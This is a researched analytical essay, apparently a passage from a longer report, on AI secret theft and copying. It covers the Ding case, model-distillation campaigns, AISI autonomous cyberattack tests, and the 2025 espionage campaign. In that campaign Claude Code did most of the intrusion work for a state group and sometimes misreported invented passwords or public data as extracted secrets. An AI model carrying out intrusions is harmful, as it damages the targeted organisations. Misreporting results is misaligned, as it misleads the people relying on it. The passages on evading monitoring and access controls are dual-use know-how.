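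Model weights from the French developer Mistral leaked in a similar way. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer posted a compressed copy of an older model online, as Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders and could not protect their computers as well as its own.

No company, court or government appears to have confirmed a theft of model weights that a leading developer was keeping to itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government or rival company that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody published the files.

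A developer can keep a theft out of the news for more than a year, as OpenAI did. In July 2024, after people who knew about the theft talked to the newspaper, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

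Anthropic accidentally leaked internal information twice in March 2026. Fortune reported that the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Days later, Anthropic shipped a version of Claude Code with an extra file that let outsiders reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. Copies spread online within hours. Anthropic blamed human error both times. Neither leak exposed model weights, but competitors could learn what the next model was good at and how Anthropic's engineers had built a successful product around the current one.

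Accidents of this kind are a problem for Kokotajlo's claim, even if people and institutions stay much the same. A packaging error can happen every time a company ships an update, so more updates mean more errors. If one update in 1,000 exposes something secret, a company that ships 500 updates a year has a leak every two years on average, and a company that ships 5,000 has five a year. If faster research means proportionally more releases, accidental leaks will increase in the same proportion unless the checks on each release improve. They probably will, because such checks are easy to automate, but this is a reason to expect better security and does not depend on people staying the same.

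### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on the software that lets thousands of chips in Google's data centres train large AI models together, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about the system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips and the software and networking equipment that connect them.

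Ding was looking for work in China at the time. The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial, reports that a recruiter introduced him to six companies there without much success. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and made his first uploads the same month. Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer in June.

It is hard to say whether this was a leak or successful spying. No published evidence shows that Rongshu asked Ding to take the files. But in August 2022 Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal document library and suggested that he tell Rongshu's software group about it. When Yuan raised confidentiality, Ding answered that the rules covered documents but not a former employee's knowledge.

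Google had several defences that could have caught Ding. It logged transfers of files out of its network, limited the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and compared the locations of employees' badges and computers. Ding got around the file monitoring by pasting text and screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software relied on. The volume of data was also a problem, as one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity and another recorded six million uploads and downloads.

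In early December 2023, Google's monitoring detected Ding uploading another 66 files, and an investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding had lent his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office to make it seem that Ding was there. Google's systems had enough information to show that his laptop was in China, but nobody noticed.

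Google found out three weeks later because someone outside the company told it that Ding had presented his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing. His slides offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google searched its logs of his activity and immediately found the old uploads. The logs had contained the evidence all along, but Google didn't discover it until 19 months after the first upload. If research had been ten times faster, those 19 months would have contained almost 16 years of progress at today's pace.

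The trial left it unclear whether anyone in China benefited. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. They said a video he sent to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds start-ups, showed him explaining technology Google had built. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

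Using the material would have been difficult. An expert witness for Ding's defence considered it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of Google's system from the 105 documents that the government called trade secrets. People with no stake in the trial had raised similar doubts. One investment firm turned Ding and Yuan down because their pitch left out too many technical points. Another company told the recruiter that Google had developed so much of its infrastructure itself that its engineers might struggle elsewhere. A rival would also have needed thousands of advanced chips for such a system to connect. This fits the Soviet experience with IBM's computers, where getting a design was much quicker than making it work.

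In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts in August for lack of evidence of that intent, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low.

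In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

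Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing, but in his August ruling he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for AI developers, because Ding used his own email account, advertised what he knew on a stage in Beijing and still went undetected for 19 months at a company with far more security staff than most AI start-ups have. A trained spy who copied the same files and kept quiet might never have been detected or counted.

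### The xAI suits and the lawful route

The lawsuits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought in 2025 concern the more ordinary case of an engineer leaving for a competitor. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of taking secrets about its chatbot Grok to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of its shares and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. A judge issued a temporary restraining order within a week. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer accepted that there would be an order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

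In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI employees to get the company's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI revised its complaint, and in June she dismissed it for good. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he revealed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

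The rulings leave open the possibility that secrets reached OpenAI. Lin was deciding whether xAI's accusations, if true, would amount to a case against OpenAI, so there was no trial at which anyone could compare the two companies' code. Even that comparison might not have settled much. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses how hard it is to prove that a defendant used stolen AI secrets. A stolen method for preparing training data, for example, may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model. "None shown" in the table's last column is therefore weak evidence that rivals gained nothing.

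Lin also held that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). An interviewer can ask how a candidate solved a problem, and the candidate can answer from general skill and experience, but passing on a specific trade secret remains illegal. In practice the line is blurry, because an engineer who knows that an approach failed at one laboratory can hardly forget it at the next. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, also does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

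Far more people move to a competitor than steal files. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure corresponds to about 18% of employees leaving each year, or about 180 from a laboratory with 1,000 researchers. Even if only one in five of them joined a rival, that laboratory alone would send its competitors 36 experienced people a year, compared with the table's seven cases for the whole industry in nearly five years.

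Staff moves fit Kokotajlo's reasoning better than the accidents do. Engineers have to interview, negotiate and give notice, and faster research does little to shorten these steps. They would also be unlikely to change employers ten times as often. Large offers could speed up moves somewhat. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But such offers don't increase the number of engineers, and each engineer can work for only one laboratory at a time.

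A speedup would also make it easier to limit what competitors learn from departing researchers. Suppose a researcher has to wait three months before joining a competitor. At today's pace, most of what the researcher knows is still useful after the wait. After a tenfold speedup, the researcher would have missed as much progress as the field now makes in two and a half years. The same waiting period would therefore protect a developer much better, where the law allows one. British law does within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year.

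### Cases per year

The seven cases can be counted by the year they began or by the year the public learned of them.

| Year | Cases that began | Cases that became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026, to October | 2 | 2 |

One or two of the recorded cases began each year, with no clear trend. AI developers grew a great deal in the same period. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. If leaks across the industry had grown as fast as OpenAI's staff, recorded cases would have risen from one or two a year to roughly ten.

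The pace of research also rose, though much less. METR estimates that it roughly doubled at Anthropic after October 2025. Four of the cases began in the 33 months from January 2023 to September 2025, or about 1.5 a year, and two began in the following twelve months. These numbers are too small to support Kokotajlo's prediction of a small rise. If cases happen at random, the chance of exactly two in a year is about 25% at the old average rate and about 23% if the rate doubled along with research. Both of the later cases were also accidents at the same company in the same month.

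At these rates, it would take about six years to tell with reasonable confidence whether the rate had doubled or stayed the same. A tenfold rise would be much easier to see, since it would bring about 15 recorded cases a year. The count so far is uninformative mainly because nobody has yet observed a large speedup in AI research.

With so few cases, the choice of which to include also matters. In September 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, including passwords and more than 30,000 messages between employees. The table omits this case because it is unclear how much of the data concerned AI research. Including it would add a leak that began in 2020 and went undiscovered for almost three years.

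Slow discovery makes recent years look safer than they were. If every theft took as long to find as Ding's, a count at the end of October 2026 would include none that began after March 2025. That gap covers the whole period in which METR found faster progress. Accidents usually surface sooner because outsiders come across them, so it is unsurprising that both cases from 2026 are accidents. Some thefts from 2026 may not enter the count until 2028, and others may become known only if somebody tells a reporter, as happened with the intrusion at OpenAI.

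Greater attention, by contrast, raises the number of recorded cases. When prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, the attorney general and the director of the FBI commented publicly on the case. In 2026 a stray file in a programming tool made international news, though it would probably have interested few people in 2022. Companies may also be watching their employees more closely, which would uncover more thefts even if no more were taking place.

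Even a clear rise in actual thefts would not reveal its cause, because developers were employing more people who knew secrets at the same time as the secrets became more valuable. Ding's correspondence shows how progress can make theft more tempting. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yuan wrote to him that the path to human-level AI was open and that it was time to build a team. Within weeks they had a plan to buy a large number of chips and train a language model. But Ding had made his first uploads six months before ChatGPT's release, so excitement about it can explain at most why he continued.

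The number of recorded leaks and thefts will probably remain a poor guide to spying even if research speeds up tenfold or more. If a race lasted 0.3 years, the short end of Kokotajlo's range, a theft that takes 19 months to discover would be found more than a year after the race ended. In a three-year race, the same theft would be found about halfway through if it happened at the start.

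## How far followers trail, and what they copy through public access

The gap between the leading AI developers and their followers is easier to observe than leaks and thefts, and it reflects everything the followers learn, whether they steal it, read it in a paper or work it out themselves. AI progress has sped up since 2024, so one can check whether the gap changed at the same time. This is only a weak natural experiment, because the pace only doubled, and money, chips and the number of competitors changed too.

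The evidence for the faster pace comes from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in three of the four measures it tested, apparently because of reasoning models such as o1.

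### Measuring the lag

Epoch compares the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These companies are reasonable examples of followers because they have far less computing power than the American leaders.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag rises to six months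 if the open model must have the higher score in the main estimate.

Epoch AI had reported a lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The newer figure lies inside that interval, so the two estimates do not show that the lag grew.

At 15 points a year, three months of progress is 3.75 points and four months is 5. But the gaps Epoch measured directly were larger, at 7 points for the earlier period (90% interval 0 to 14) and 8 points for 2026 (7 to 11). The lenient test explains most of the difference, since it counts an open model as caught up when the closed one is probably still better. The stricter estimate of a six-month lag corresponds to 7.5 points, close to the measured 8. Followers are therefore about half a year of progress behind, and perhaps more, since Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks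 and that closed developers do not always release their best models.

The leading developers are much closer to one another. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 about three weeks later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed both in early February. A lead of a few weeks is shorter than the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo considered decisive even at a hundredfold speedup, although unreleased models could make the true lead longer.

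### Before and after April 2024

Epoch's averages don't separate the slower period from the faster one, but its published scores allow a rough comparison. The table shows how long each level of performance had existed before an open model reached it. The first two rows use Epoch's judgement of which models performed equally well, and the others compare each open model with the closed models that scored just below and just above it.

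| Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Age of that level |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | About 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, and o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update), May 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024, and o1, December 2024 | 5 to 9 months |
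| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025, and o3, April 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 to 8 months |

Other measurements also show that followers took a long time to reach GPT-4's level. In late 2024, TIME reported an earlier Epoch estimate that open models were about a year behind and that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, also found a delay of more than a year. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, then came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

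The lag seems to have shrunk from fourteen months to six. If followers always needed the same number of months, it would have stayed constant in time and doubled in points. Instead it went from about 9 points (fourteen months at the old pace) to 7.5 (six months at the new pace), so followers appear to have sped up at least as much as the leaders. Taken at face value, this is evidence against Kokotajlo's view that copying stays at a human pace.

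However, the slower period contains only one clear case of catching up, and it has another explanation. Few companies were training large open models when GPT-4 came out, so the first followers had to build teams and buy chips. The best closed models also improved little in the meantime. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 4 points more than GPT-4 had 15 months earlier, so Llama 3.1 could catch up despite a late start. The acceleration that followed came largely from one new approach, which others could reproduce once they knew it worked. If AI systems do the research, whoever has the best AI and the most chips to run it on may progress fastest.

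The trend also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each advance by the leaders opens a gap that followers narrow by reverse-engineering and distilling it. A difference of a month or two between two averages may therefore reflect only when in the cycle each was measured.

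### One model, several lags

How far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed leading American models depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index it matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models in their own tests.

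The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting security flaws. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was still 6 to 7 months behind in October on Epoch's own cyber index.

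Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranking above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But a model can match another at coding and still be worse elsewhere, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

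All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, whereas a clock-time lead is how long the followers will need to reach where the leaders are now. At a constant pace the two are equal. But suppose a leader four months ahead suddenly speeds up tenfold while the follower continues at today's pace. Four months later, the follower reaches the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking lag is still four months. In that time, the leader has made progress that would take the follower 40 months. The measured lag could therefore stay steady even as the leader starts to pull away.

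### Two explanations for a steady lag

Suppose the followers really do stay four months behind. One explanation is that knowledge leaks at a constant calendar rate, so that whatever the leaders discover reaches everyone else four months later. Another is that the followers make the same discoveries independently but started later, like the second car on the motorway ramp in Kokotajlo's example. If *F*(*t*) is the followers' level at time *t* and *L*(*t*) is the leaders', both explanations give

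*F*(*t*) = *L*(*t* − 4 months).

The length of the lag alone doesn't show whether followers depend on leaks or work independently. When a leader becomes more secretive, the lag should grow if followers depend on leaks and stay the same if they work independently. In both cases, a lag that stayed at four months would equal 3.3 years of today's progress at a tenfold speedup and 33 years at a hundredfold speedup. The second figure is just above the thirty years that Kokotajlo considered decisive.

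Neither explanation is complete, because several other things affect the lag. Followers and leaders read each other's published research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information came fairly close to reproducing it, scoring about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Even a follower that understood an innovation immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

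Release choices also distort the measured lag. A closed developer may finish a model months before releasing it, which makes the measured lag too short. A follower may keep its best model closed, as Alibaba often does, so comparing open models with closed ones makes that follower look further behind than it is.

The largest handicap for followers is computing power. Epoch reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms add nearly a factor of three. Using the lower figure, effective computing power grows about twelvefold a year, or tenfold in 11 months. By this rough calculation, a follower with the leader's algorithms but a tenth of its computing power should trail by 11 months, yet the measured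 lag is four to six. To trail by only that much, followers must get three to four times as much out of each chip as the calculation assumes.

They may do so through their own ingenuity, since a shortage of chips forces them to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that save computing power. They may also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which would make part of the advantage an illusion. Epoch considers distillation the most compelling of the explanations it examined.

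### How distillation works

To distil a rival's model through public access, a developer assembles a large set of questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and coding tasks. It sends them to the rival's model (the teacher) through ordinary paid accounts and collects the answers. It also tries to obtain the teacher's written reasoning, because a model can learn much more from the steps than from the final result. It then discards wrong or repetitive answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

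Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. For each answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

−[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*yₙ*)],

where *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the tokens of the teacher's answer and *p*(*yᵢ*) is the probability the student gave to token *yᵢ* after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gave a 20% chance adds 1.6 to the total, and one to which it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

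In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outside customers usually see only the token the teacher picked, so they learn less from each answer and need more of them.

In the best-known experiment, published in January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models on them. The table gives Epoch's summary of the results for Alibaba's Qwen models. AIME is a difficult maths competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

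| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine tenths of the teacher's AIME score. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size as that student by trial and error, without a teacher, and that model scored only 47%. Copying a good reasoner worked much better for a small model than learning to reason from scratch.

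Very few answers can be enough to bring out an ability that the student nearly has. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected the reasoning of Google's Gemini on 1,000 questions and used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME, a test of only 30 questions, rose from 27% to 50%, or from 8 correct answers to about 15. The experiment is still the closer parallel to a real follower because the team had only the teacher's text.

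Both experiments measured skills that the training examples covered. Distilled models often do worse on questions that require recalling many facts, and abilities that nobody asked the teacher to show may not carry over at all. Training on the teacher's answers also doesn't reveal how its developer built it, so a follower gets a better model but not the method for building the next one. To go further, the follower will still need to do its own trial-and-error training. Epoch makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. This is about the size of the unexplained advantage in the calculation above.

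### The accusations of 2026

American developers began publishing figures on distillation in February 2026. Google described someone who had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning, which Fast Company Middle East also reports. OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek were getting around its access restrictions.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cited internet addresses, payment and account patterns, and data in requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

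In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale. The memo included no data that outsiders could check, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. In June, Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

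DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data included some text from those models. This is plausible, because such text was common online by 2025. For the same reason, the fact that a model sounds like ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of a campaign. Epoch mentions rumours that Anthropic's own models may have been trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

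Even if Anthropic's figures are right, the three companies would have benefited to very different degrees. Epoch estimates that, at 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models. American developers also had an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copying, because this strengthens the case for export controls on chips. The accusations are evidence that some followers copy heavily through public access, but not that most of their progress comes from it.

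### Why this route could speed up, and how a leader can close it

Distillation has none of the human delays that slow an employee's theft or a spy's recruitment, because programs write the questions, send them, check the answers and train the student model. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

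The training is also quick. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which 64 modern AI chips could do in roughly nine hours. Better AI would shorten the remaining work of choosing useful questions and judging answers that have no simple check. If research ran ten times faster and developers released models ten times as often, followers could probably distil them ten times as often too, even if leaks and spying barely increased.

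But followers can only distill a model they can query. Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for one month before selling it, and followers need three more months to copy it, which puts them four months behind. If a tenfold speedup shortens the copying but not the wait, the gap depends mainly on how long the leader waits.

| After a tenfold speedup | Wait before release | Time to copy | Gap at today's pace |
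|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and copying both speed up tenfold | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 4 months |
| Only copying speeds up | 1 month | 0.3 months | 13 months |
| The leader waits longer | 6 months | 0.3 months | 63 months |

In the last row, instant copying would shorten the gap by only three months. These numbers are invented and leave out the followers' own research, but they show why withholding the best models would be so effective.

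Withholding its best models would cost the leader income, as Christiano argued, and the best models earn the most. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the newest closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Withholding might also achieve little if a competitor a few weeks behind kept selling access to its own model, since followers could distil that model instead. Withholding therefore works best for a leader that is well ahead.

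Partial measures against distillation have a mixed record. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers in September 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 still appeared four months later. Developers can also block suspicious accounts or sell their strongest models only to customers they have checked. METR's assessment of Anthropic included models that the company had not released, so some withholding already happens. If distillation accounts for all of the followers' unexplained advantage, blocking it completely would lengthen their lag from 4–6 months to about 11.

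## Tests and incidents of AI in intrusion and defence

A follower that can no longer query the leader's models may try to break into the leader's computers. Kokotajlo's claim is about how many of these attempts succeed, and AI could increase attempts much more than successes. For example, if spies made ten times as many attempts but better defences cut their success rate from 10% to 2%, successful break-ins would only double.

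### Simulated attacks

The British institute AISI tests whether AI models can carry out long cyberattacks by themselves. In its simulated company network, The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

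AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between the two versions. If they were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had finished it before. By July, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder.

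In an attack this long, a small improvement in reliability at each step makes a model much more likely to finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts would have to succeed at 96.3% of the steps it tries. To finish 60%, it would have to succeed at 98.4%.

In the simulation, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If each step carried a 5% chance of a defender noticing and ending the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through 32 steps unnoticed, and a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 12%.

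A 12% chance of getting into each company would be enough for a criminal who doesn't care whom he robs. If he attacked ten such companies, he would have a 71% chance of getting into at least one. A spy who wants one particular AI project's secrets can't switch to an easier victim, and each failed attempt may alert the project. Attempts that take little effort therefore help criminals more than they help a rival developer.

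AISI also gives models shorter tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in an isolated system. It uses the results to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI says it is unclear whether they are the start of a faster trend.

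The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving any one out gives 4.1 to 5.0 months. The newest models are harder to measure because the tests have too few difficult tasks. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

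Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. AI's skill at intrusion thus seems to be growing about as fast as its skill at programming. This fits Christiano's view, which Kokotajlo accepted, that spying technology would speed up about as much as the rest of AI. But an AI that can complete tasks six times as long will not necessarily break into six times as many companies, and measuring that effect requires evidence from real attacks.

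### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed somebody using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a small number" of them.

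The attackers chose the targets, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers stepped in to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, sometimes reporting passwords that did not exist or presenting public information as a secret it had extracted. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

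heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that outside experts questioned how independently the AI had worked and criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces that others could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers had not invented anything new. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in showing that powerful models need careful owners, and Meta had an interest in open models.

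The share of the work the AI did determines how many attacks one team can run. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, and this share refers to their time, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets as before. If the critics are right and people did half, the team can attack only twice as many.

Neither figure shows that the group stole more than it would have without AI. If three of the thirty attacks succeeded, a team working by hand might have matched that by choosing six targets carefully and getting into three of them. Anthropic's account is therefore good evidence that AI increases the number of attempts, but weak evidence about successes.

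Data on a larger group of attackers give a similar impression. Anthropic gave Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, records on 793 attackers whom Anthropic's staff had flagged between March 2025 and February 2026. Passwork, which sells password software, summarises the resulting evidence as showing that generative AI is scaling up known techniques rather than inventing new ones. This is less of a threat to a company that already defends itself well against those techniques than to one that has relied on being too small to attract attackers.

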